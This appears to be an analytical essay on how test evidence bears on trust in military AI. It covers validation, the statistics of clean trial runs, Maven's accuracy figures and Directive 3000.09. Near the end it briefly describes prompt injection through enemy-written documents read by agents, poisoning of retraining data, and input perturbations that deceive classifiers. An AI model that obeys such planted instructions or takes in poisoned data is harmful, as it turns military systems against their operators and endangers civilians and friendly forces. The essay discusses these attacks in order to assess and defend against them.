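# Trust and verification in military AI: how the lack of proof of a system's abilities affects willingness to rely on it

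## What it means to trust and to verify a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to pick out objects in drone video, rank possible targets, plan operations and steer weapons. For each use, somebody has to decide how far to rely on the software, often before anyone has seen it work in a real battle. Militaries try to settle this beforehand through test and evaluation, which means running organised trials and judging from the results whether a system works. Trials of an AI system tend to leave more questions unanswered than trials of a truck, because the system's output can depend on details of the surroundings that testers cannot all reproduce. People often infer that commanders will distrust such systems and leave them unused.

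In a hypothetical case, an artillery officer is watching drone video of a wood when software draws a box around a vehicle and labels it a mobile missile launcher, with a score of 91%. The vehicle will be under the trees in about twenty seconds. The officer has only a blurred shape and the label to judge by. If she accepts the identification, guns will fire on the vehicle, but if she rejects it, a launcher may survive to shoot down a friendly aircraft. This kind of software is a decision-support system, which recommends or ranks options, such as targets or plans, for a human to accept or reject.

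The 91% is the software's own score for its output, so it helps her less than it seems to. Someone has to run trials to find out whether 91 of every 100 vehicles with that score are launchers.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Suppose the contract calls for software that correctly identifies vehicles in 90% of daytime drone images. The contractor tests it on 5,000 images, and it passes by getting 4,600 (92%) right.

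Validation means checking that a system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. The officer needs to tell launchers from fuel trucks in wet woodland, where the enemy hangs netting over the real launchers and builds plywood copies. If the 5,000 images came from a desert range with no decoys, the software can pass verification and still be useless to her.

A system's operating conditions are the places, weather, targets, enemy actions and uses for which its developer claims a given performance. An army's use of the system can change these conditions, because an opponent who discovers what fools the software will do more of it. People often call a system "unverified" when they mean that nobody has validated it for the fight it is going into, and most of the worry about military AI is about this lack of validation.

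### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's expectation that a system will do its job when they stand to lose something if it fails. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, found that most definitions of trust share this sense of vulnerability. Some scholars refuse to apply the word to machines because they think trust presumes goodwill, and present software has no motives. Balis and O'Neill do apply it to machines, and require only positive expectations about the machine's behaviour. Their definition suits an officer deciding whether to rely on a system, who is unlikely to be concerned with its motives.

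Reliance means acting on a system's output or handing it a task, whether or not the user trusts it. An officer may think the software has probably misidentified a launcher and fire anyway, because her orders are to engage every launcher it finds. Or she may trust the identification completely and hold fire, because the rules require a second source. Trust can be measured with a questionnaire about soldiers' feelings towards the software, and reliance with a log of the identifications they accept and reject, but it is risky to infer one from the other.

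What counts as reliance also depends on the system's default. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026. The doctrine describes current practice as one in which a human initiates actions, and it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Under the current arrangement, an officer who freezes for twenty seconds has in effect rejected the system's identification of a target, but the same delay would amount to accepting it if the software started the engagement unless she stopped it.

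Trustworthiness is how much a system deserves to be trusted, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Calibrated trust is trust that matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand. Suppose 95% of a system's launcher labels are correct in open desert, but only 60% are correct in woodland. An officer with calibrated trust relies on the system in the desert and doubts it in woodland. An officer who trusts it moderately everywhere trusts it too little in the desert and too much in woodland, even if her average level of trust is about right.

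Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, as when a user accepts the woodland labels as readily as the desert ones. People with algorithm aversion tend to reject a machine's advice even when it is right or better than their own judgement. They might, for example, ignore the desert labels after one mistake.

Nobody can apply any of these labels without knowing how accurate the machine is. If nobody has tested it in woodland, for example, nobody can say whether an officer who rejects its output there is showing algorithm aversion or good sense. Apart from any psychological effect, then, missing test evidence removes the standard for calling trust too high or too low.

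### Whose trust is at issue

Balis and O'Neill assume that military AI needs the trust of operators, commanders, political leaders and the public. It also needs the trust of the official who approves a system for issue to the forces. These people make different decisions and stand to lose different things.

The operator, here the artillery officer, decides about one vehicle. If the software is wrong, she may kill civilians or soldiers on her own side, and she has to answer for it. Her commander decides whether the unit uses the software, and for what. He risks the mission and his unit's lives, and he will be blamed if the errors form a pattern. He can also restrict the software to open country, which she can't do in her twenty seconds.

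The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of Directive 3000.09, requires two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. If they approve a weapon by mistake, the mistake affects every unit that receives it.

Political leaders risk the war effort and their alliances. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned in a letter about the Directive that an incident could lead other countries to restrict or revoke American access, basing or overflight rights. He added that because the penalty is so large, an adversary has a reason to cause such an incident deliberately by manipulating a hastily fielded system.

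The approving official and the officer using the system also work from different evidence. The official can read the test report. The officer has what the screen shows her, her training and what her colleagues say about the software, and she may reasonably assume that somebody checked it before it reached her. An approval based on weak evidence can therefore increase trust further down the chain of command.

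### The claim as a chain

The claim examined here is that nobody can establish a military AI system's abilities before combat, so nobody can predict its behaviour in combat, and the person responsible for the result will therefore not rely on it.

Whether anyone can establish a military AI system's abilities is a factual question, and the answer will differ from system to system. Some writers refer instead to a system's "intelligence level", a loose term for how capable it is across tasks and unfamiliar situations, for which there is no agreed scale. Taken strictly, the claim that nobody can establish a system's abilities is true of everything, since no number of successful drops proves that a parachute will open next time. The claim is more informative if it means that trials cannot reduce the doubt enough for the decision at hand. How far trials can reduce it is a statistical question.

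The step from unknown abilities to unpredictable behaviour comes closest to being logically necessary. If "abilities" means how the system performs in its operating conditions, then almost by definition, someone who does not know them has no good basis for predicting its behaviour. The step still has two gaps. First, engineers can sometimes put a limit on behaviour without knowing the ability. For example, a munition with fuel for ten kilometres cannot hit a town twenty kilometres away, however poor its target recognition. Second, a well-established ability does not make single outcomes predictable. If software identifies vehicles correctly 95% of the time, an officer still cannot tell whether it is wrong about a particular vehicle.

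The last step, from unpredictable behaviour to refusal, is a claim about what people do, and only observation can settle it. For missing evidence to lead to refusal, a person must know that it is missing, trust the system less because of it, and act on that lower trust. An officer may not know what the testers did or didn't do. She may know and trust the label anyway, or she may distrust it but obey a standing order to use the system. An experiment at West Point set out to measure whether knowledge of testing changes what people do.

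Some people who make the claim probably mean that the answerable person *should not* rely on the system. Unpredictability alone does not settle that either, because the right choice also depends on what happens if the person doesn't use the system. A ship's captain with a missile twenty seconds away and an unproven defence system may do best to switch the system on, because the alternative is being hit.

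### Directive 3000.09 and the 2017 objection

In US policy, the worry goes back to the Department of Defense's original *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). It applied to semi-autonomous weapons and to autonomous ones, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. The directive required rigorous verification and validation, and realistic test and evaluation, of both kinds. The weapons had to work as anticipated in realistic environments against enemies who adapt. The analysis had to cover "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is behaviour that nobody designed and that arises when the system meets a complicated environment.

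Verifying a military AI system on a test range is difficult because testers must show what the weapon will do while an opponent tries to make it do something else, and must also look for behaviour that nobody expects.

*AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski, 2017) is a study for CNA, a research organisation that works largely for the US Navy. Ilachinski compared these requirements with the test practice of the time and concluded, for four reasons, that the practice could not meet them.

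1. **The number of internal states.** Nobody can search all the states that an autonomous system can be in.
2. **The physical environment.** The system's behaviour depends on its surroundings, so testers have to try the two together, and the combinations become unmanageable.
3. **Unpredictability.** Complex systems that adapt will produce novel behaviour in some situations, and existing tests were too coarse to deal with it.
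4. **The operator's trust.** Trust is not a property that a system carries around with it, and existing practice only tested systems in closed, scripted settings.

If a scene has twenty features, such as light, rain, range and type of netting, and each can take five values, there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, different scenes. Testing them all at one trial per second would take about three million years.

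That calculation rules out testing everything, but testers can still learn a good deal from a well-chosen sample, as testers of ordinary software and aircraft have always had to. The environment is the more serious difficulty for the artillery officer, because a sample helps only if it resembles the place where she will be fighting, and the enemy partly determines the conditions there.

The argument from unpredictability relies on Ilachinski's demanding definition of autonomy, which requires a system to respond to situations its designers neither programmed nor anticipated. An image classifier that stops learning after delivery only partly fits this definition, though its response to an unusual enough image can still surprise its designers. The problem of trust concerns the human rather than the machine, and it seems the easiest to fix. Testers could run unscripted trials with real operators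 and record what they do.

Ilachinski also argued that a single certificate cannot cover a system that keeps learning in service, so the military has to retest it periodically, at intervals that depend on its history. He based his whole argument on the general nature of such systems, not on a trial of a particular weapon. It makes a strong case against the possibility of complete proof, but a weaker one against useful evidence.

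The Pentagon reissued the Directive in January 2023 and kept the demand for realistic testing. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that the old text said these measures would "ensure" that weapons behave properly, while the new text says they will "provide sufficient confidence". He called this a softer requirement. The new wording is also more accurate, because no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an adaptive enemy, but it leaves open how much confidence is sufficient and who decides.

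The officer's software may not need the senior approval. The Department of Defense excludes systems that are not weapon systems from the Directive, and that exclusion would cover a stand-alone program that only recommends targets. If engineers make the program part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the Directive requires testing but not approval by under secretaries. Outsiders can learn little about how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules; it has been "largely unforthcoming" about the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

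The text is due to change again. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The update was due by September 3, but no new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI's *Смерть от тысячи порезов* ("Death by a thousand cuts"), a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting. According to the same summary, American and Russian diplomats in Geneva struck requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" operation from a draft UN text on autonomous weapons.

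Nine years later, the gap Ilachinski described still seems to be open. The White House gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standardised methods for testing AI, which suggests that there were no settled methods yet. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The auditors questioned one official from each of ten military AI projects, out of more than 300. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and periodic retesting would need at least that. Six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use, which could mean either that the projects were in trouble or that the teams were checking carefully. Ten projects are too few to generalise from,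 and some were at an early stage.

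## Turning "intelligence" into claims that can be tested

Intelligence has no agreed scale, so nobody can write a specification for it or verify that a system meets one. If a contract called for "intelligence level 7", testers would not know which tests to run. The Pentagon could invent a scale, but a single number would still be a poor guide for a commander, since the same system can be very good at one job and very bad at another.

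War on the Rocks, an American defence site, cites results from HalluLens, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) for language models. Leading models made up answers to between roughly 27% and 85% of the short factual questions, and to as many as 94% of the questions about things that don't exist. Some of that spread probably comes from differences between models, and developers replace models every few months, so the exact figures will go out of date. Still, an officer who had only seen such a model summarise reports competently would have had no reason to expect it to make up answers this often.

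A good benchmark score may not carry over to a mission either. *Overhead MNIST* (2021) tested a small neural network on tidy satellite thumbnails of things like helicopters and parking lots, none of them deliberately hidden. The network labelled 96.4% of them correctly, compared with about 94% for a human labeller. A soldier watching drone video first has to find the object, which an enemy has tried hard to hide.

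### Intelligence and autonomy

A system's capability is separate from its autonomy, which is how much it does without a human. A sea mine from 1915 is highly autonomous because it explodes without human approval, but it can do little more than react to a ship. A language model that drafts a campaign plan is far more capable, but it isn't autonomous if nothing happens until an officer acts on the draft.

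Autonomy at least has published scales. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) reviews several of them. Carmakers use a five-level scale from SAE, an engineering society. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale has ten levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts. The artillery officer's launcher software would move from level 5 to level 6 if the army changed its default from waiting for approval to acting unless vetoed, but it would be no better at recognising launchers.

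Other researchers calculate a score. According to Pittman's summary, Meakin (2021) counts the changes in a system's surroundings, subtracts the number of times a supervisor stepped in, and divides the result by the number of changes. With 200 changes and 20 interventions, the score is (200 − 20)/200, or 0.9. Because the score doesn't measure whether the system acted correctly, a drone that flew to the wrong village without any help would still get the maximum score of 1.

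Pittman objects that all these measures depend on knowing a system's goals and design, which an observer of an unfamiliar drone would not know. A system in use may also show more or less autonomy than its designers stated. He therefore proposes measuring autonomy from behaviour alone. The observer starts with a table of what a human would do in the situation, such as a car driver's turns, and records which of those actions the machine performs. A program then turns both sequences into strings of symbols and computes the edit distance between them, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to make them match. The distance gives a score from 0 to 5.9, which maps onto SAE levels 1 to 5.

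This is a sketch without trial data, and its scoring can give odd results. A driverless car that did exactly what a human driver would do has an edit distance of zero and lands on the lowest level, while one that made the same turns in a scrambled order would score higher. Pittman treats the result only as a minimum, which reduces the problem but makes a score of "at least level 1" nearly uninformative. Even a good measure of autonomy would not show whether the machine's actions were right.

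A specification should still state the system's level of autonomy, because that determines who can catch a mistake. An army can tolerate more false labels if an analyst has five minutes to check each one than if the software starts the engagement.

### A claim that a trial can refute

Instead of stating a level of intelligence, the army can write a claim that names the task, the operating conditions, the measure of success, the acceptable error rates and what the system will be compared with. The officer's tool for recognising vehicles in drone video can serve as an example.

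"Recognise vehicles" is too vague to define a task, because finding a vehicle, telling a launcher from a fuel truck and telling whether the people inside are combatants are separate tasks. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for AI in targeting, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers going home. The US military rejected his claim. A test of vehicle detection would have scored the software's output as correct whoever was in the vehicle. For the artillery officer, a more precise task might be to mark every missile launcher in view within five seconds.

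The operating conditions might be woodland in daylight, seen from one to three kilometres up, with netting and decoys. The claim should also list what it excludes, such as falling snow. Testers can't apply a standard deduction for bad weather, because it affects some systems more than others. *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022) compared two neural networks that detect people in drone images, with and without artificial snowflakes. The snow cut one network's accuracy from 73.1% to 58.2% and the other's from 94.3% to 89.7%.

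"Accuracy" is a slippery measure of success, and it helps to count different errors separately. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019), which set people and software to look for armed individuals in images, separated the hit rate (the share of targets found) from false alarms (unarmed people marked as targets). Suppose the officer's software produces these results on test footage of 1,000 vehicles:

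| | Labelled "launcher" | Not labelled "launcher" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The software correctly labels 90 of the 100 launchers (90%) and mislabels 45 of the other 900 vehicles (5%) as launchers. A third of its 135 launcher labels are therefore wrong. Its overall accuracy is 94.5%, but software that never labeled any vehicle a launcher would score 90%.

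The labels become less reliable if launchers are rarer in the real wood than in the test footage. If only 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the same error rates produce 90 correct launcher labels and 495 wrong ones for every 10,000 vehicles, so about 15% of the launcher labels on the officer's screen would be right.

*Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* distinguishes two kinds of misses: search errors, where the observer never noticed the target, and recognition errors, where the observer noticed it but took it for a friend. In software, a search error means the score for that spot never passed the threshold for drawing a box. Engineers can reduce search errors by lowering the threshold, but this causes more false alarms. Fixing recognition errors is more likely to require better training images.

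Somebody with authority over the mission has to choose the acceptable error rates before the trial, or people will be tempted to accept whatever rates it produces. Suppose an officer needs nine in ten "launcher" labels to be correct, in a wood where 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher. If the software detects 90% of the launchers, it can mislabel only about 1 in 1,000 of the other vehicles, one-fiftieth of the rate in the table.

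The comparison is usually with humans doing the same job, but there is no fixed "human accuracy". People often compare models with a reported human score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that a more careful study produced very different results. On 590 of the 1,000 categories, the best human labeller made fewer than 1% errors and did much better than the best models. So the army should specify which analysts it is comparing the system with, and give them the same footage and the same five seconds.

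The full claim might then be that the software marks at least 90% of launchers within five seconds, mislabels at most 1 in 1,000 other vehicles, and does no worse on either measure than analysts with two years' experience. The claim would apply to daylight video of woodland, filmed from one to three kilometres up, with netting and decoys but no falling snow. A trial could show this claim to be false.

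### What Maven's 60% leaves out

"Maven" can mean several things. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the programme, which began in 2017, from its target-recognition software. The Maven Smart System is a separate platform, built on software from the data company Palantir, that shows the target-recognition software's detections and many other feeds on one map.

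The best-known accuracy figures are for recognition. War on the Rocks reports that, as of 2024, Maven identified 60% of objects correctly in evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, while human analysts identified 84% in the same evaluations. Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson seems to have been the first to report these figures publicly.

Very different systems can average 60% on a test. Suppose a system gets 80% of desert images and 20% of snow images right, and two-thirds of the test images show desert. Its average is 60%. In a winter campaign where nine in ten images show snow, the same system would get 26% right.

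Manson's account suggests that the real differences were about this large. She told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine they failed to recognise objects in snow and couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. Detection scores there dropped to between 10% and 30%, and recovered only after the team collected images of Russian tanks and the vendors retrained the software. On boats with a single camera, a drop of ocean spray can disrupt tracking.

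These figures come from an interview, without sample sizes or scoring rules, so they can't complete the 2024 evaluation. They do show that a percentage means little without details of the test behind it. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that the first algorithm reached about 80% a week into combat trials in the Middle East. That figure and the 60% from 2024 probably came from different objects, places and scoring methods, so the difference isn't good evidence that Maven got worse.

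The comparison with humans also has gaps. According to Manson, the Maven team at first had no human baseline. The team also thought the comparison unfair, because the software could search areas that no human could and pass what it found to an analyst. This objection is reasonable, since the software's 60% should be compared with zero in areas where no analyst would have looked.

Where an analyst does look, the software's value depends on whether it misses the same objects as the analyst. If 60% and 84% are the hit rates of the software and the analyst, and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.40 × 0.16 = 6.4% of objects, so at least one will find 93.6%. If the software misses everything the analyst misses, together they will find 84%, and the software adds nothing except perhaps speed. The published averages are consistent with either case.

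Users may also care which objects the software misses. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites earlier research in which people distrusted detectors and underestimated their reliability when the detectors failed on images that looked easy. A soldier who sees Maven miss a tank in plain view may stop relying on it, even if it is more accurate than he is on difficult images.

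No newer public accuracy figure seems to exist. CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System has by all accounts improved dramatically, but the most striking figure CSIS gives is for productivity. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. A small team can process targets quickly and still get many of them wrong. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm. The military keeps secret how many strikes the algorithms assisted, so outsiders can't easily credit or blame the software for the change in casualties.

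### Plans with no answer key

The Maven Smart System now also includes language models, and American forces used one in the war with Iran. A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS said such models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. These abilities are harder to test than vehicle recognition. Suppose a model recommends crossing a river by the northern bridge, and the brigade loses a third of its vehicles there. Nobody will ever find out whether it would have lost half of them at the southern bridge.

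In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) argues that reliability is the wrong standard for what the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call mysteries, as distinct from puzzles. A puzzle, such as the identity of a vehicle, has a right answer that more data can bring people closer to, while a mystery, such as what the enemy commander intends, has no objectively correct solution. For mysteries, Pfaff would judge whether the whole team of people and machines fits its surroundings well enough to understand them and adapt.

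He divides fit into three parts. Representational fit is whether the team picks up the relevant facts, such as a rising river, and presents them clearly without overwhelming anyone. Inferential fit is whether its explanations are plausible and suited to the context, or rest on a chance pattern in old data. Adaptive fit is whether the team makes decisions in time and revises its picture when results come back. Commanders and staff would assess all three in every decision cycle and watch for drift.

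One argument for this is that a model's reliability can mislead people about the team. Pfaff cites Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because its users stop checking it. He also points out that soldiers already judge combat units by how they work as a whole, rather than part by part.

But Pfaff offers no thresholds or trial, so two officers who disagreed about fit would have no way to settle it. The people judging fit are also using the system under pressure, and a fluent explanation can be plausible but wrong. Because fit becomes clear over repeated cycles, a commander has little evidence of it before the first battle unless exercises can provide those cycles.

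Pfaff's category of future-oriented output includes predictions as well as plans, and testers can score predictions against events. *Raven Sentry* describes an AI system that helped American intelligence staff predict attacks in Afghanistan in 2019 and 2020. If such a system gives each of 100 possible attacks a 70% chance, about 70 should happen. Testers need to be careful when scoring these forecasts, because troops who act on a warning may prevent the attack and make a good forecast look bad. Testers can also check much of a plan, including whether the bridge can carry a tank and whether the brigade has the fuel to reach it. It seems better to test those parts in the ordinary way and keep judgements of fit for the rest.

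### Assessing the decision itself

Testers can also examine how a machine reached its decision. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), written for the Pentagon at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, divides a machine's decision into perceiving, reasoning and selecting an action. If a drone attacks a fuel truck, it may have mistaken the truck for a launcher. It may have recognised the truck but wrongly inferred that it belonged to a missile battery. Or it may have perceived and reasoned correctly but selected a bad action. The sensor may also have been faulty. These faults all lead to the same outcome, but each needs a different repair.

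Sparrow and colleagues conclude that testers can't validate complex decision-making from mission results alone, and that designers must build in instruments that record the internal steps. They also doubt that testing a sample of situations would be enough, since nobody knows how often each situation will arise, even without an enemy. That seems too pessimistic for the launcher software, because testers can sample within the conditions stated in the claim and report results for those conditions only. The objection is much stronger for a machine that generates its own courses of action, because even listing the conditions is hard.

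The recommended approach is an assurance argument, which combines all the available evidence into a case that the system is dependable. Armed forces already accept such arguments for explosives. Analysts must show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below one in a million or one in ten million, which no affordable number of trials could establish.

The paper also warns that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. This matters when comparing machines with people, because human analysts make scattered mistakes, while every copy of a program may mistake the same plywood decoy for a launcher.

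The weakness of the approach is that much of the equipment it required did not exist. Sparrow and colleagues called instrumenting machine decisions an open challenge, and acknowledged that some AI does not divide cleanly into perceiving, reasoning and selecting. Language models are an awkward case because the reasons they give for a recommendation may not be what produced it.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's call

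In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software that connects to any vendor's AI model, runs benchmarks on it and reports the results. The project is called MYSTIC DEPOT (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* found that the Pentagon lacked standard, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses, and War on the Rocks reports that it relies on vendors' own benchmarks.

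The requirements closely resemble the procedure for the launcher software. Peck, a defence journalist, writes that they include identifying the capabilities that matter for a mission, breaking these into smaller measurable tasks and establishing what counts as a good score. The harness must compare humans alone, AI alone and the two together, a comparison missing from the Maven averages. It must also simulate failing networks and attack the models with hostile prompts. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* adds that the benchmarks must prevent vendors from scoring well merely by training a model for the test.

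Proposals were due by March 24, and the Defense Innovation Unit does not appear to have announced an award since. Any winner will find some scoring rules much easier to write than others. Engineers can determine whether a bridge can carry a tank, but to score the choice of bridge, the company would need a panel of officers or a simulated battle. It would also have to show that the panel or simulation was a good guide to a real battle.

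## How much a test can prove

Once the army has a claim that a trial can refute, testers have to decide how many trials to run. Suppose they show the launcher software 30 camouflaged launchers and it finds all of them. Software that missed half of all launchers would almost certainly have missed at least one of the 30, so the testers can rule out a failure rate that high. They can't conclude that the software never misses a launcher, but a short calculation shows which lower failure rates they can also rule out.

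### What a clean run rules out

Call the true failure rate p. The software succeeds in one trial with probability 1 − p and, if the trials are independent, in all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this value the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. For 30 trials without a failure, it is 9.5%. For a larger number of trials, n, it is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 300 failure-free trials the limit is about 1%, and lowering it tenfold requires ten times as many trials.

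The same reasoning gives the number of trials that testers need for a given target, with or without a failure:

| Success rate to show, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes 299 trials if there are no failures and 473 if there is one. Testers have to decide how many failures they will allow before they start. If they plan for 299 trials but extend the test to 473 after seeing one failure, software that fails 1% of the time has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

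"95% confidence" means that software with a failure rate right at the limit would pass the trial only one time in 20. It does not mean that the software has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on what people knew about the software before the trial.

Good software can also fail the test. The claim was that the launcher software finds at least 90% of launchers and mislabels at most 1 in 1,000 other vehicles. If testers allow no errors, the software has to find 29 out of 29 launchers and label 2,995 other vehicles correctly to support both parts of the claim. Software that really finds 95% of launchers would pass the first part only 23% of the time. Software that mislabels only 1 in 10,000 other vehicles, a tenth of the claimed maximum, would still fail the second part about a quarter of the time. Testers can make these failures less likely by allowing a few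 errors, but then they need more vehicles.

Running 2,995 trials on stored images may take minutes. At one live firing a day, 299 trials take ten months and 2,995 take more than eight years. Because of the same arithmetic, no manufacturer can show through flight tests alone that a part fails less than once per billion flight hours, and developers of driverless cars count their test miles in millions.

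### Trials that repeat one another

The formula requires the number of independent trials, and test data often contain fewer than they appear to. Suppose a drone films 50 vehicles and the testers cut the video into 3,000 images, 60 of each vehicle. If the software gets all 3,000 right, the formula gives a limit of 0.1%. But images of the same vehicle taken a second apart are nearly identical. If the software always gets either all 60 images of a vehicle right or all 60 wrong, the testers have run only 50 independent trials, and the limit is 5.8%.

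The 3,000 images are usually worth somewhere between 50 and 3,000 independent ones. To estimate how many, survey statisticians divide the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of images per vehicle and r, from 0 to 1, is how strongly results for the same vehicle are correlated. With m = 60 and r = 0.5, the images are worth about 98 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 3%. After a clean run, the testers can't estimate r from their results, which are all the same. They have to get it from other data or assume the worst case, r = 1.

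AI agents make independence even harder to achieve. An agent is a program that pursues a goal through many steps and chooses for itself which sources to search and which software tools to use. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that each step depends on the one before it, so a small early difference can change the rest of the run. Two staffs that give the same planning agent the same problem may get different plans, even if neither has made a mistake.

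Testers can work with results that vary between runs, just as people can count the results of coin tosses. Memory is a bigger problem, because if an agent remembers earlier trials, the trials are not independent, and by the two-hundredth the testers are testing a somewhat different agent. They can wipe its memory before each run, but then the agent they test lacks the accumulated knowledge it will have in the field.

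### The range and the battlefield

If the contractor's 5,000 images are independent and all show desert, the 92% result puts the software's true success rate in desert between about 91% and 93%, but it doesn't narrow the range for wet woodland.

A single untested condition can greatly raise the upper limit on a system's failure rate. Suppose the software passes 299 clean trials in daylight woodland, which puts the upper limit there at about 1%, but one in ten of the officer's uses is in falling snow, which the trials left out. The results don't rule out that the software fails every time in snow, so the upper limit on her overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. Another 3,000 clean trials in the same woodland would lower this only to about 10.1%, while ten clean trials in snow would lower it to roughly 3.5%. A test programme with a fixed budget should usually run its next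 trial in a condition it has not yet tested.

Assuming total failure in snow is very pessimistic, and engineers often have reason to expect better. They know how cold air affects a shell, so they can predict its flight in winter from firings in summer. They have much less basis for such predictions with learned software. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), such components may have no underlying physical model from which testers can predict outputs. The guidebook's example is a vehicle that should recognise stop signs but has instead learned to brake at a certain shade of red. It would pass every test in which the only red object was a stop sign.

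The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, reports that most of the models it considered were deterministic, meaning that the same input gave the same output. The randomness came from outside, through sensor noise, missing data, faulty equipment and weather, and it affects every sensing system. The committee thought AI differed from other sensing systems because theory offered little help in predicting how a model would respond to such disturbances, and because models often failed abruptly and in ways that made no sense to people.

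Soldiers also change the conditions of use. The GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, was meant for buildings and other fixed targets until aircrews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. The September 2025 guidebook cites this as the kind of change testers should expect. Trained crews made the adjustment for the bomb, but an autonomous drone on a new kind of mission relies on its software to adjust, and the earlier trials may not have covered that mission.

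### An enemy who picks the conditions

A failure rate is an average over situations that testers chose more or less at random, but an enemy will try to create the situations in which the system fails. Suppose the launcher software fails only on launchers under one pattern of netting, and 1 in 100 launchers in the trials had that netting. The software would then succeed 99% of the time in testing. If the enemy finds out and puts the netting over every launcher, the software will fail every time the officer uses it.

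A better test score would not have protected her much. If the system had scored 99.9%, the fatal netting would have been rarer among the test cases and perhaps harder to discover, but just as useful to an enemy who found it. Against an intelligent opponent, a system's average performance matters less than its performance in the worst case the opponent can find and has the resources to create.

With learned software, the worst case can also look harmless. The Department of Defense warns that small, clever changes to an input can easily deceive such components, and that an autonomous system may have no human operator to notice anything wrong. An agent built on a language model has a further weakness because it reads documents that the enemy may have written. Richard and colleagues describe attacks in which an agent treats instructions hidden in a retrieved document as commands. Checking the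 document's format does not help, because the harm comes from the content.

An enemy could also interfere before the battle. The National Academies committee expected models to improve as they took in more operational data, but warned that corrupted or deliberately poisoned data could make them much worse, especially if nobody noticed. An army could therefore weaken its own software by retraining it on the latest footage.

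### More situations than anyone can try

The Department of Defense estimates that weather, terrain, traffic, bystanders, threats and friendly forces can combine in billions to trillions of ways. The number of possible situations isn't in the formula, so a random sample of 299 gives as much information about a trillion situations as about a million, just as a pollster needs roughly the same sample size for Belgium as for Brazil.

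Testers cannot draw a random sample from a war that hasn't happened. Even if they could, the sample would probably miss rare but important situations. If 1 scene in 10,000 has a school bus parked beside the launcher, a random sample of 299 scenes has a 97% chance of including none of them. An officer who wants to know how the system performs in a forest in the rain also needs more than an average over all conditions. To make a separate 99% claim for each combination of five kinds of weather and four kinds of terrain, testers need 20 × 299 trials, or 5,980.

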